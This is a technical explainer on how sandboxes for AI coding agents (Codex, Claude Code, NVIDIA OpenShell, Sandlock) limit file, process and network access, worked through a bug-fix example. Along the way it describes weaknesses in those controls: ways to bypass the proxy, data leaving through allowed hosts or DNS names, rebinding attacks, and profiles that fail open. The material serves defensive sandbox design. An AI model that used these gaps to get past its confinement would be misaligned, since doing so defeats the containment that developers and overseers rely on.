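Protecting all of `.git` interferes with the bug fix, because git writes to that folder whenever it fetches or commits, and Codex's rule makes those commands fail inside the sandbox. A narrower rule that protected only the hooks and git's settings file would let most git commands work. But whoever wrote it would have to know every file in `.git` that can cause a program to run, which brings back the problem of listing everything harmful.

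The package folder is harder to protect because pip has to write programs there. The developer can reduce the risk by running the project's code only in a sandbox, including after the agent has finished.

### Limits on the processes themselves

Process rules are meant to keep code from interfering with another process or becoming a more powerful user, which file rules don't prevent. OpenShell won't run the agent as root, the Linux administrator account. It also gives the agent none of the capabilities, the separate powers that make up root's authority.

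Even an ordinary account can give the agent too much access. Linux identifies a file's owner by number, so if the policy assigns the agent a number that already belongs to a system account, the agent gets that account's access to any shared folder. NVIDIA notes that low numbers often match existing system accounts and recommends a dedicated account.

The `no_new_privs` flag then keeps the process from gaining privileges later. Programs such as `sudo` normally run with root's powers no matter who starts them, but not when this flag is set. The agent therefore can't use `sudo apt install` to add a missing compiler that one of the project's packages needs. Somebody has to install it before the session.

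A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at every system call. It receives the call's number and arguments and returns a decision. It can't check a file name, because the argument is only the memory address where the name is stored. The filter can therefore block all disk mounting, but it can't allow one file and refuse another.

NVIDIA groups the system calls that OpenShell blocks by the danger they pose:

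- Calls such as `mount` can help code to break out of a container.
- Calls such as `ptrace` let one process inspect or control another. Debuggers like gdb depend on `ptrace` and won't work, although Python's built-in debugger doesn't need it.
- Calls such as `io_uring_setup` give code unusually direct access to the kernel. This one sets up a queue for requesting file and network operations without a separate system call for each, so a filter would never get to check them.
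- A few calls could help code to evade the filter. OpenShell also stops the agent from installing filters of its own, so programs that build their own sandbox, as web browsers do, may fail.

Users can't change this list of system calls. Fixing it in advance makes sense because hardly any Python project needs to mount a disk or load a kernel module, whereas folders and hosts differ from one project to the next. Most developers also couldn't write a good allowlist of system calls, because they know that their tests write to `/tmp` but not which calls Python uses to manage memory. A library update can also change which calls are used. If the allowlist left out a call the program needed, the program might crash with an error that doesn't indicate the cause.

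A denylist is also less risky for system calls than for files, because an allowed call still has to pass the other checks. For example, the filter lets any process try to open a file, but Landlock then blocks files outside the policy. The filter is mainly meant to keep code from tampering with those other checks. OpenShell does use an allowlist where there are few legitimate options. The same filter permits four families of network and local sockets and refuses the rest.

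The order of these steps matters because each one removes powers that an earlier step may have needed. OpenShell starts its trusted runtime without root's powers and blocks mounting and kernel modules. The process that will become the agent then applies the Landlock rules to itself. It installs the remaining filters just before it loads the agent.

Code can also exhaust the machine by starting processes until nothing else can run, an attack called a fork bomb. NVIDIA lists fork bombs among the threats that its process layer covers, but the controls it describes for that layer, the restricted account and the system-call filters, don't count processes. Linux can limit the number of processes per user account or per control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. If the agent shares the developer's account, a control-group limit suits it better, because a per-account limit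 would also count the developer's own programs. The limit has to leave room for normal work, because a compiler or a parallel test run can start dozens of processes at once.

### The defaults in Codex and OpenShell

Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes Codex as running commands on the user's own machine within file and network limits that the user controls. By default, it can read almost anywhere, write only in the workspace and not use the internet, according to Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Every command starts inside the sandbox, and everything it launches stays there. The three operating systems need different machinery for this:

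| Sandbox | Reads | Writes | Mechanism and process limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on macOS | Almost everywhere | Workspace, except the three protected folders | A Seatbelt profile that child processes inherit |
| Codex on Linux | Almost everywhere | Same | bubblewrap, with a separate view of running processes, plus a seccomp filter |
| Codex on Windows | Almost everywhere, once setup has granted access | Same | A separate user account and a restricted token |
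| OpenShell | System folders, working directory, `/tmp` and listed paths | Working directory, `/tmp` and listed paths | Landlock, a non-root account without capabilities, and seccomp filters |

Codex's Linux sandbox has changed within a year. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that it used Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block the network. It now uses bubblewrap, which makes it easier to keep `.git` read-only inside a writable project.

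Windows had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen's team rejected AppContainer, the system's native sandbox, because it is designed for applications whose exact needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may run git, Python, a package manager or any other tool. The team also rejected Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, partly because Codex has to work with the developer's real files and tools.

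On Windows, Codex uses the permission lists that the system keeps for each file. It creates an identity called `sandbox-write`, which belongs to no person, and gives it permission to write in the workspace. It then runs each command with a write-restricted token, a set of credentials for which Windows checks every write twice. The account running the command must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a short list attached to the token. `sandbox-write` is on that list, so writes in the workspace succeed, while writes in most other places fail the second check.

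The list also includes Everyone, the Windows identity for all users, so a folder that any user may write to passes both checks, even if it is outside the workspace. On a machine with such folders, W is larger than the policy suggests, and a developer who relies on the sandbox should look for them.

The first version ran commands under the developer's own account. Wiesen's team then moved them to dedicated accounts, mainly so that Windows Firewall could block network access only for sandboxed commands. Setup now requires administrator rights as a result. One Windows user normally can't open another's home folder, so the separate accounts would have hidden the developer's private files by default. To keep the tools working, the team had Codex grant the new accounts read access to the developer's home folder and several system folders.

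Users can widen W by adding writable folders, and companies can limit which sandbox modes their staff may choose. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the company's own settings, which allow the read-only and writable-workspace modes but not the full-access mode. They also add `~/development` to the writable folders. If an engineer keeps every project there, an agent fixing a bug in one could damage all the others.

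## How network rules are written

To install packages for the bug fix, pip has to reach `pypi.org` for the package index and `files.pythonhosted.org` for the downloads. Most agent sandboxes let it connect only through a proxy that checks each destination against an allowlist.

### One connection from pip to the package index

In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, as Anthropic documented it in October 2026, a connection from pip goes through these steps:

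1. The harness starts pip in a network namespace with no link to the real network. It also sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tell programs where to find the proxy.
2. pip reads the variable and, instead of connecting to `pypi.org` itself, sends the proxy a request for a connection to `pypi.org` on port 443. A small relay program carries this request out of the namespace.
3. The proxy compares the host name with the denied and allowed domains.
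4. If the policy allows the name, the proxy looks up its numeric address and checks that it isn't an internal one. It then connects and passes data in both directions.
5. If the name isn't on the list, the connection waits for approval or, under stricter settings, fails at once. After a refusal, the harness adds the blocked host's name to the command's output, so the model can see what went wrong.

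pip then goes through the same steps for the download server. If the list contains only `pypi.org`, pip finds the package but can't download it.

Without the closed namespace, programs could bypass the proxy. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the proxy variables, and hostile code could do the same. The namespace blocks all direct connections, so programs such as pip need the proxy to reach the network. With both in place, a program that ignores the variables can't connect even to an allowed host. It fails with an error such as "Network is unreachable", which a model could mistake for an outage.

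Other sandboxes block direct connections in different ways. On macOS, Seatbelt stops Claude Code's commands from connecting to anything except the proxy. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's Docker containers have no network, only a private Unix socket to the trusted process outside, and its virtual machines have no network device. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, OpenShell's outer barrier depends on a network plug-in that enforces the cluster's rules, and NVIDIA tells operators to check that theirs does.

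Sandlock doesn't need the program's cooperation. When a rule names a particular host, the kernel pauses the program's attempt to connect and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. According to Wang and Zheng, the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy against the allowlist and makes the connection itself. The program can't switch to another address after the check, because the supervisor connects to the address in its own copy.

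### What each kind of rule can tell apart

A network rule can look at the numeric address and port, the host name, or the individual web request.

| A rule about | Can separate | Can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | One server from another, or one port from another | Sites that share an address |
| Host name | `github.com` from an attacker's domain | Two repositories on GitHub, or a fetch from a push |
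| HTTP method and path | A fetch from a push, or one repository from another | Operations that differ only in the body of the request |

Rules based on destination addresses are the simplest to enforce, because every connection has one. But large hosting services put many sites behind one address, so code allowed to connect to a model provider's address might also reach an attacker's site there. Wang and Zheng call address rules "necessary but not sufficient" for this reason.

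A host-name rule avoids that problem if the name the proxy receives is reliable. But the rule still covers all of GitHub, although the agent needs only one repository to fix the bug.

HTTP, the protocol of the web, allows finer rules because each request has a method, such as GET to retrieve data or POST to send it, and a path that identifies what the request is about. When git fetches over HTTPS, it first sends a GET request to a path ending in `info/refs`, then a POST request to one ending in `git-upload-pack`, so named because the server uploads the code to git. A push uses `git-receive-pack` instead, so a rule can allow fetching and block pushing.

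Network rules can't rely on the HTTP method alone to identify read-only requests. The `read-only` preset in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, so it would refuse the POST request that git needs for a fetch, even though fetching changes nothing on the server. To permit fetches, the policy has to allow POST for the specific path that git uses.

Some services specify the action in the body of the request. In GitHub's interface based on GraphQL, a query language, reading a repository and deleting one can both be POST requests to `/graphql`. OpenShell can parse these requests, so a policy can allow queries but refuse the `deleteRepository` operation. Each such protocol requires its own parser, and whoever writes the rules has to know the service's operations.

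### Decrypting traffic to read the requests

Nearly all of this traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https`. A proxy that only forwards the data can't read the request's method, path or body. It gets the host name from the program but can't confirm that the encrypted request is for the same site. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox may be able to exploit this gap to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

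A proxy can read the requests if it decrypts them. When pip tries to connect to PyPI, the proxy answers in PyPI's place with a certificate for `pypi.org` signed by the proxy's own certificate authority. A certificate authority confirms the identity of websites, and pip accepts the certificate only if it trusts that authority. The proxy then decrypts the request, applies the rules and, if they allow it, sends the request to the real PyPI over a second encrypted connection.

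OpenShell's proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic by default so that it can apply request rules. OpenShell creates a new certificate authority for each sandbox and sets environment variables that tell git, curl, Node and common Python libraries to trust it. A program that relies on its own built-in list of authorities will reject the connection. A server that requires the client to present its own certificate will also reject it, because the proxy can't present that certificate. OpenShell has a `tls: skip` setting for such hosts, but the proxy then can't apply request rules to them.

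Proxies that inspect traffic can also cause smaller compatibility problems. Anthropic's instructions for using a decrypting proxy with Go-based tools on macOS, such as GitHub's `gh`, involve the `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` setting. Anthropic also notes, in its separate network documentation, that some companies' inspection proxies mishandle compressed requests, so users may have to turn compression off.

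Decryption also makes the proxy a more valuable target, because it handles source code and access tokens in readable form and programs in the sandbox depend on it to check the real server's identity. Giving each sandbox its own certificate authority limits the damage if its private key leaks, since other programs on the machine don't trust that authority. Wang and Zheng made decryption optional in Sandlock because the programs inside have to trust the sandbox's authority.

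A policy that separates fetching from pushing requires decryption. Decryption has some value even without such rules, because it lets OpenShell's proxy check that the host named inside each web request matches the host that the policy allowed. This check closes the gap that Anthropic describes, except where the policy skips decryption or the traffic isn't HTTP.

### The proxies in Claude Code, OpenShell and Codex

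| Product | With no hosts listed | What the rules can check | Encrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A new host needs approval | Host name and port | Stays encrypted by default |
| OpenShell | A new host needs approval | Host, port and program, plus optional request rules | Decrypted by default |
| Codex | The network is off | Host name, if the proxy is on | Decryption is optional |

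Claude Code's experimental `tlsTerminate` setting makes its proxy decrypt traffic. The proxy uses the decrypted traffic only to insert credentials, not to filter content. A team that wants rules for individual requests can replace the built-in proxy with its own, but Claude Code's domain lists and local-address check then no longer apply to that traffic.

In Codex, the network and the proxy have separate switches. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on the proxy while the network is off has no effect. If the network is on but the proxy is off, commands can connect to anything. If both are on and no domains are listed, commands can't reach any external host. An empty domain list can therefore mean either full access or none, so a reviewer should check both switches before reading the list.

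OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer format, still in beta, which combines file and network rules in one named profile. Its domain rules look like this:

```toml
[permissions.project-edit.network.domains]
"example.com" = "allow"
"**.example.com" = "allow"
"ads.example.com" = "deny"
```

A deny rule overrides a broader allow rule. In Codex, `**.example.com` covers `example.com` and all its subdomains, but in OpenShell it covers only the subdomains. A pattern copied from one product to the other can therefore match different domains.

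Codex's proxy accepts ordinary web-proxy requests and SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol that can carry other kinds of traffic. The proxy can allow a connection, refuse it, or decrypt it before passing it on (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*).

When a policy changes during a session, a program may already have a connection open to a host that the new policy forbids, so OpenShell closes connections that it allowed under the old policy. Most programs reconnect automatically, and the proxy then checks the new connections against the new rules.

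### Name lookups and internal addresses

Connecting to `pypi.org` requires looking up its numeric address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. A domain's owner chooses the address its name leads to, and can pick one inside somebody else's network. A proxy that checks only the name could then connect agent-generated code to an internal service.

Proxies therefore check the address as well. The main ranges to consider are:

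- Loopback addresses, such as `127.0.0.1`, lead back to the same machine, where a database or debugger may accept connections without a password.
- Link-local addresses include `169.254.169.254`, where many cloud providers run a metadata service that can give a machine its access credentials.
- Private addresses, such as those beginning with `10.`, belong to machines on an internal network.

OpenShell always blocks the first two kinds. It allows a private address only if the policy includes the exact host name or the address range. Claude Code refuses a name that resolves only to loopback, link-local or the machine's own addresses, unless the user also allows the address itself. It skips this check when an upstream company proxy does the lookup. It lets an allowed name resolve to other private addresses. Codex blocks all three kinds by default, but a user can make an exception for one local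 address or set `allow_local_binding` to allow wider access. OpenAI turns on `allow_local_binding` in its own company policy so that Codex can use `localhost`, the name for the same machine.

In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a domain name changes its address between the check and the connection, so the proxy approves a public address and then connects to an internal one. The reliable defence is to pin the address, which means connecting only to the one that passed the check. Sandlock looks up each listed name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result. This rules out wildcards and could break a long session if a service moves to another address. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces the risk without eliminating it. Users who expect hostile DNS should add controls at a lower level.

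A DNS lookup can carry data out of the sandbox, because a name server outside receives the name. OpenShell can let ordinary database programs connect without a web proxy, and in that mode it answers lookups only for hosts that the policy allows. NVIDIA still recommends exact names over wildcards in this mode. A wildcard permits lookups for any matching name, and code could hide data in the part of the name it chooses. OpenShell logs failed lookups, but only after the data has left the sandbox.

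In Claude Code on Linux, `localhost` is private to each command, so tests can start a web server and connect to it, but they can't directly reach a database the developer started outside the sandbox.

### A network allowlist for the bug fix

Suppose the project is at `github.com/acme/project.git` and the harness runs inside OpenShell. The network policy could look like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
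  github_fetch:
    endpoints:
      - host: github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: /acme/project.git/info/refs
              query:
                service: git-upload-pack
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /acme/project.git/git-upload-pack
    binaries:
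      - path: /usr/bin/git
  python_packages:
    endpoints:
      - host: pypi.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
      - host: files.pythonhosted.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3*
  model:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.model.example
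        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: /v1/chat/completions
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/agent
```

The first entry lets git fetch this one repository and nothing else. The `service` condition excludes pushes, which also begin with a GET request to `info/refs` but use a different `service` value. The paths must match the address in the project's git settings, including whether it ends in `.git`. If the project installs a dependency directly from another GitHub repository, that repository needs its own rules.

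The second entry lets pip read from PyPI but not send anything in the body of a request. The third covers calls to the model and uses a made-up host name. Each `binaries` list names the programs that may use the entry. `enforcement: enforce` replaces OpenShell's default audit mode.

It is easy to forget the model. Docker gives an example policy for its own agent sandboxes that allows only package registries and GitHub, then warns that this would also cut the agent off from its model. Claude Code doesn't need such an entry, because its sandbox covers the shell commands and not the harness. Its list for the bug fix can be much shorter:

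`"allowedDomains": ["github.com:443", "pypi.org:443", "files.pythonhosted.org:443"]`

Leaving out `:443` would allow every port on those hosts. Even with the port, this list allows both fetching from and pushing to any repository on GitHub, not just the project's.

NVIDIA's defaults fall between the two. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* gives the baseline for Deep Agents, an agent that its NemoClaw software can set up inside OpenShell. This baseline permits only GET requests to PyPI but full access to `github.com` and GitHub's API. That access suits an agent that opens pull requests but is more than the bug fix needs. NemoClaw also offers a "Personal" level, which lets any program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on ports 80 and 443. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted personal work with trusted prompts and data.

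### Data that leaves through an allowed host

Code can still send stolen data to an allowed host, and NVIDIA describes each allowed endpoint as a possible route for data to leave. An allowlist limits the destinations, so its value depends on what an attacker can collect at each one.

Allowing GitHub by host name is a serious risk, because anyone can open an account there and receive data. Allowing PyPI's two download hosts is a smaller risk, because people publish packages through a separate host, `upload.pypi.org`. Docker's example policy includes the wildcard `*.pypi.org`, which appears to cover the upload host too. Even a service that only supplies packages can be a weak point, as an internal package repository was in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

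Network rules can also allow only HTTP methods meant for reading. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in the cloud version of Codex to limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This blocks ordinary uploads, but code can still put data in the path of a GET request. A request to a host that the attacker controls would deliver the data to the attacker, while a request to PyPI would send it only to the package index's own servers, which makes the leak much less useful.

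Narrow paths do more to protect the GitHub connection. Under the policy above, a poisoned package could not push the project's code to an attacker's repository, because the proxy would refuse both the path and the operation. This works well because the project has a single known address. Narrow paths would be harder to write for PyPI, where even a small project may download dozens of packages, each with its own path.

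Path rules don't protect the credential that git uses for a private repository. To protect it, OpenShell gives git a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real token, much as the cloud version of Claude Code does. Code that steals the placeholder can't use it elsewhere.

OpenShell also limits each managed credential to a list of particular hosts, ports and paths. Allowing another host in the network policy doesn't extend this list. If a program sends the credential's placeholder to a host that the policy allows but the list doesn't include, the proxy refuses the request. NVIDIA warns against widening the network policy to fix that error.

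Claude Code has a similar feature called masking, which requires the experimental decryption setting. Each masked credential can have an `injectHosts` list of the hosts that may receive it. If the user omits this list, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every allowed domain. With the short list above, a GitHub token could reach PyPI's servers if a program sent the placeholder there. A careful policy should therefore always set `injectHosts`.

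Keeping the credential outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. While the session runs, code in the sandbox can still use the placeholder for anything that the policy and the token permit. A token that can only read one repository is therefore safer than one with access to the whole account. A placeholder also doesn't protect data already in the sandbox, such as source code.

Another possible defence is to search outgoing requests for secrets. OpenShell includes an example filter that removes text resembling one common kind of access key. NVIDIA says the filter isn't guaranteed to find or fully remove sensitive values, so it may catch accidental leaks but is weak against code that disguises what it sends.

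A stronger option is to remove network access when the task no longer needs it. Wang and Zheng trace the danger to the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. They propose splitting a task into stages so that the one handling untrusted content has no network access. Codex's cloud version similarly installs dependencies with network access during a setup phase, then runs the agent offline by default. It also removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts.

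For the bug fix, a developer could fetch the code and install the packages first, then start the agent with network access blocked for its commands. The harness would have to run outside that sandbox to reach the model. A poisoned package that activates during the tests would have no allowed host to send data to. If the agent finds halfway through that the fix needs another package, somebody has to repeat the setup or reopen the connection.

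## Rules about a process and rules about a binary

To block network access for the tests but not for pip, a sandbox has to apply different rules to each. Whether it can do this depends on each rule's subject, meaning what the rule applies to.

A per-process rule is about a running process. In an agent sandbox, a launcher sets it before any agent-generated code runs, and every descendant inherits it. The rule binds git, pip and the tests alike, as well as any program that the agent compiled a minute ago. A per-binary rule is about an executable file. It applies only when a process running that file makes the request or, in some systems, when the file is among the process's ancestors. For network access, the two kinds look like this:

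`per-process: allow(p, h) = h is in H(tree(p))`

`per-binary: allow(p, h) = h is in H(binary(p))`

Here p is the process trying to connect to host h, and H gives the hosts that the policy allows for a process tree or a binary. Suppose a shell creates a child process, which then loads git. The child is still in the same tree, so a per-process rule allows it the same hosts as before. But its binary has changed, so a per-binary rule allows it git's hosts instead of the shell's.

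### Sixteen permitted connections or four

The bug fix involves four programs and four hosts. If the whole process tree shares one allowlist, every program can reach every host on it, so the policy permits 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of program and host. The work needs only four of them:

| Program | Model API | `github.com` | `pypi.org` | `files.pythonhosted.org` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Needed | – | – | – |
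| git | – | Needed | – | – |
| pip | – | – | Needed | Needed |
| Tests | – | – | – | – |

Ideal per-binary rules permit only those four. The gap widens as the project grows, because every program can reach each new host on a shared list. If the agent also had to read a documentation site, the shared list would permit 20 pairs and the per-binary rules 5.

Some of the 12 unneeded pairs are more dangerous than others. git doesn't need PyPI, but connecting to it would probably do no harm. Four of the unneeded pairs belong to the tests, which run code from packages that possibly nobody on the project has read. The pair of tests and GitHub is probably the most dangerous, because that code could send stolen data to GitHub.

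Four is also a best case, since it assumes the sandbox can tell the programs apart. Normally, pip and the tests both run in the Python interpreter, so a real per-binary policy may also let the tests reach pip's two hosts.

### Systrace and SELinux

Per-binary rules are much older than coding agents. Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, presented Systrace, which checked a program's system calls against a policy. A child process inherited its parent's policy, but when a process loaded a new program, Systrace could switch it to the policy stored under that program's name. The policy for a DNS server, for example, let the server listen on the DNS port. If the policy didn't cover a call, Systrace either asked the user or refused the call.

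This approach requires a policy for each program. At monkey.org, a company that provided Unix accounts, staff and users had policies for about 250 applications. A later presentation from OpenBSD, one of the operating systems that Systrace ran on, described Systrace as hard to use intelligently and said that an attempt to make it mandatory had failed. The only success it listed was OpenSSH, which used Systrace to confine the code that handles a connection before the user logs in. That code has a narrow job, which presumably made its policy easier to write than one for git or Python.

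SELinux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel, puts a step between the binary and the rule. Its rules are about types, which are labels on files and processes. The type of a process is called its domain, and the program that a process executes can move it into a new domain. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* explains this with `passwd`, the command for changing a password:

1. The program file `/usr/bin/passwd` has the label `passwd_exec_t`. The file `/etc/shadow`, which holds password data, has the label `shadow_t`.
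2. One rule lets processes in the domain `passwd_t` read and write files labelled `shadow_t`.
3. Another rule makes `passwd_exec_t` an entry point to `passwd_t`, so a process can enter the domain by executing a file with that label.
4. When a user runs `passwd`, the process leaves the shell's domain, enters `passwd_t` and can update the password. SELinux denies whatever no rule allows, so a process in an unauthorised domain can't write to `/etc/shadow`, even with root's powers.

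The third step requires more than permission to execute the file. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Tutorials/How does a process get into a certain context* explains that SELinux attaches no meaning to the labels' names, so the policy has to connect the file's label to the domain explicitly. The starting domain also needs permission to enter the new one. A mail server has no reason to change passwords, so Red Hat's policy never lets it enter `passwd_t`. In principle, a policy for the bug fix could use the same control to let the agent's shell, but not the tests, start git with network access.

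An SELinux domain can cover several binaries. The manual page *passwd_selinux(8)* lists both `passwd` and `chage`, which changes when a password expires, as entry points to `passwd_t`. The rules therefore apply to groups of programs that need the same access, which keeps the policy shorter than one with a separate list for every file.

### An AppArmor profile for the agent

AppArmor, another access-control system in the Linux kernel, attaches its rules to a program more directly. Each profile is an allowlist for a program, which it usually identifies by path. Much simplified profiles for the bug fix might look like this:

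```
profile agent /usr/local/bin/agent {
  network inet stream,
  /home/user/project/** rw,
  /usr/bin/bash rix,
  /usr/bin/git Px -> agent-git,
  /usr/bin/python3* Px -> agent-python,
}

profile agent-git {
  network inet stream,
  /home/user/project/** rw,
  /home/user/.gitconfig r,
}

profile agent-python {
  /home/user/project/** rw,
}
```

Working profiles would need many more entries, for example for system libraries. Following the manual for AppArmor 5.0, the kernel would apply these as follows:

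1. When someone starts `/usr/local/bin/agent`, the kernel finds the profile with that path and applies it. The agent can now open ordinary network connections, change files in the project and start the three listed programs.
2. The agent starts the shell, bash. The letters `ix` mean "inherit", so bash runs under the agent's profile.
3. bash starts git. `Px` moves the new process to `agent-git`, which can also read git's settings. If that profile didn't exist, AppArmor would refuse to start git. The capital P also clears environment variables that bash could otherwise use to change how git behaves.
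4. bash starts the tests with `python3 -m pytest`. The process moves to `agent-python` and loses the network.
5. If bash tries to start any other program, AppArmor refuses, because no rule lists it.

`python3 -m pip` would also run under `agent-python`, so the developer would have to install the packages beforehand. AppArmor's network rules work with addresses and ports, not host names. They can block all network access for the tests. Limiting git to GitHub, however, would require listing GitHub's addresses, which change.

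The letters in each execute rule determine whether a missing profile makes AppArmor fail closed or open:

| Rule | Rights of the new program | If its profile is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `ix` | The same as the program that started it | Not applicable |
| `px` | Its own profile | AppArmor refuses to start it |
| `cx` | A profile that applies only when this parent starts it | AppArmor refuses to start it |
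| `pix` | Its own profile | It inherits its parent's rights |
| `pux` | Its own profile | It runs without AppArmor's limits |
| `ux` | No AppArmor limits | Not applicable |

The `cx` rule suits a developer's machine because it can confine git when the agent runs it without restricting the developer's own use of git. The manual advises against `ux` in almost all cases.

AppArmor denies by default only for processes that have a profile. A process without one runs with just the ordinary Linux permission checks, according to the kernel's documentation page *AppArmor*. If an update moved the agent to a different path and nobody changed the profile, the agent could start unconfined without any error.

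### Rules that depend on how a program was started

A per-binary rule for git applies equally to every git process, whether the agent ran git to fetch the latest code or a test script ran it for some other purpose. A poisoned package could therefore use git's network access by running git, if the sandbox lets it.

TOMOYO Linux, a further access-control system for the kernel, can separate these cases. As TOMOYO Linux's guide explains, it normally places each process in a domain named after the whole chain of programs executed to reach it. For the bug fix, two git processes might have these histories:

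`... /usr/local/bin/agent /usr/bin/bash /usr/bin/git`

`... /usr/local/bin/agent /usr/bin/bash /usr/bin/python3 /usr/bin/git`

The agent's shell started the first git process, and a Python program started the second. An administrator can give the two domains different rules, for instance allowing network access only in the first.

*Re: RFC TOMOYO Linux* (2007) is a mailing-list exchange about the TOMOYO developers' proposal to add it to the Linux kernel. In it, Toshiharu Harada gave the example of bash, which gets different domains depending on whether someone logs in at the machine, logs in over the network or starts a second bash from the first. Another developer raised an objection that still applies, asking why SELinux's domain transitions couldn't do the same job with rules for classes of equivalent programs instead of for each binary.

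The objection is stronger for agents. A server starts its programs in much the same order every day, but an agent may run the tests directly, through a build tool or from a script it has just written. Each route produces a different history, and a strict policy would block any that nobody had anticipated. TOMOYO can also apply the same rules to a program however it was started, but those rules would no longer distinguish between the two git processes.

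### Rights that shrink and rights that grow

Landlock lets a child process drop rights it inherits from its parent but not gain new ones. If git needs access to GitHub, the shell that starts it must have that access too, and so must every process above it inside the sandbox. The launcher can remove that access from the tests with an additional ruleset, but only if it can detect when they start.

Per-binary rules can give a child process rights that its parent lacks. For example, a shell without network access can start a git process that has it. This keeps the shell's own rights small, but anything that can start git can then use git's rights. SELinux limits this risk by controlling which domains may transition to git's domain.

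Agent sandboxes commonly set the `no_new_privs` flag, which conflicts with this kind of growth. With the flag set, AppArmor allows a change of profile only if it can prove that the new profile permits nothing that the existing confinement forbids. In the example above, `agent-git` permits reading git's settings and `agent` doesn't, so AppArmor would refuse the change. The administrator would have to give the agent every right that any of its tools needs, which defeats much of the purpose of separate profiles.

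OpenShell avoids the conflict by making its per-binary decisions outside the sandbox. The restrictions on the process never loosen. A trusted supervisor identifies which program is trying to connect and either provides the connection or refuses it.

### How OpenShell combines the two

Per-process rules are useful for limits that should hold whichever program is running. For example, a single rule on a process tree can stop anything the agent starts from reading the SSH key. Per-binary rules alone could do this only if the system also blocked every program not named in a rule from reading the key. Per-binary rules are useful for exceptions, such as letting git contact GitHub.

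| Intended limit | One per-process policy | Per-binary rules |
|---|---|---|
| No program started by the agent can read the SSH key | Yes | Only if unlisted programs get no access |
| git can reach GitHub but the tests can't | No | Yes, if the tests can't start git |
| git can fetch for the agent but not for a test script | No | Only if the rule also considers what started git |
| pip has network access for one package but not for another | No | No |

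OpenShell uses per-process rules for files and per-binary rules for the network. In NVIDIA's documented policy format, each network entry has a `binaries` list, but the file section has no such field, so every program in the sandbox has the same file access. The earlier policy for the bug fix lets git read `/home/user/.gitconfig`, so the tests can read it too. If that file contained a password, the file rules would not stop a poisoned package from reading it, although the network rules might stop the package from sending it out.

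The network rules limit each program to its own hosts only if the policy's author keeps the entries in separate blocks. OpenShell allows a connection when the host and the program match in the same block. If someone merged the policy's three blocks into one to tidy it up, all the listed programs could reach all four hosts, and so could the tests, which run in Python. The policy would again allow 16 pairs of program and host.

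In NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, only `/usr/bin/git` may fetch code from GitHub, but both `claude` and `node`, the general-purpose program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, may reach Anthropic's API and four related hosts. A JavaScript project's tests would usually run in `node`, so they could reach the API too.

Naming the program also makes refusals more informative. OpenShell's log records the binary along with the host and port. If `python3` tries to reach GitHub during the tests, the developer can see that the request didn't come from git. With a shared allowlist, the proxy would allow the connection.

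### A separate policy for each command

Another option is to start each command in a sandbox of its own. The rules are still per-process, but each process tree is small and does one job. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock around this idea, with a policy for each command or for each stage in a pipeline. The bug fix could use three:

| Command | Network | Writable folders |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch with git | `github.com` | The repository |
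| Install with pip | `pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org` | The package folder, pip's cache and temporary files |
| Run the tests | None | Temporary files |

The agent stays outside these sandboxes and keeps its own connection to the model. Together, the policies permit the same four pairs as ideal per-binary rules. They also separate pip from the tests, even though both run in Python, and a test script can't gain network access by starting git. Unlike OpenShell's file rules, they can change file access between steps.

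Kurchuk and Keromytis extended Systrace so that a confined process could create policies for its children during a run and restrict them further. They suggested using this in file-transfer, mail and SSH servers, where the job is known before the parent process hands it over.

Sandlock divides enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor outside the sandbox. If a decision doesn't depend on what happens during the run, such as which folders are readable, Sandlock turns it into a Landlock or seccomp rule that the kernel enforces alone. If it depends on details such as the host's address or a command's arguments, the supervisor decides. Systrace had a similar division, and Provos's measurements show that checks in the kernel were much faster. A very simple system call took 0.35 microseconds normally, 0.46 when the kernel checked the policy and about 38 when a separate process did.

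The supervisor also lets Sandlock cut off the network when the tests start. If the agent runs the installation and the tests as one command, the program that hosts the agent can do this through a function called `policy_fn`:

1. The command tries to load the test runner, and the kernel pauses it.
2. Sandlock freezes any other process or thread that could change the arguments while the supervisor reads them. If it can't, it refuses to start the program.
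3. The function recognises the test runner and removes network access for the rest of the run.
4. The function allows the program to start, now under the stricter policy.

According to Wang and Zheng, the function can detect a change of phase but isn't a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or contain its own version. If the function doesn't recognise the tests, they keep pip's network access. Running pip and the tests in separate sandboxes from the start separates them more firmly.

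Separate sandboxes are practical only if they start quickly, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. On a six-core AMD machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to running `/bin/echo` (median of 20 runs). The command took about 6 milliseconds in total, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long. At one command per second, Sandlock would add about 0.3 seconds per minute, while starting a Docker container for each command would take about 16 seconds.

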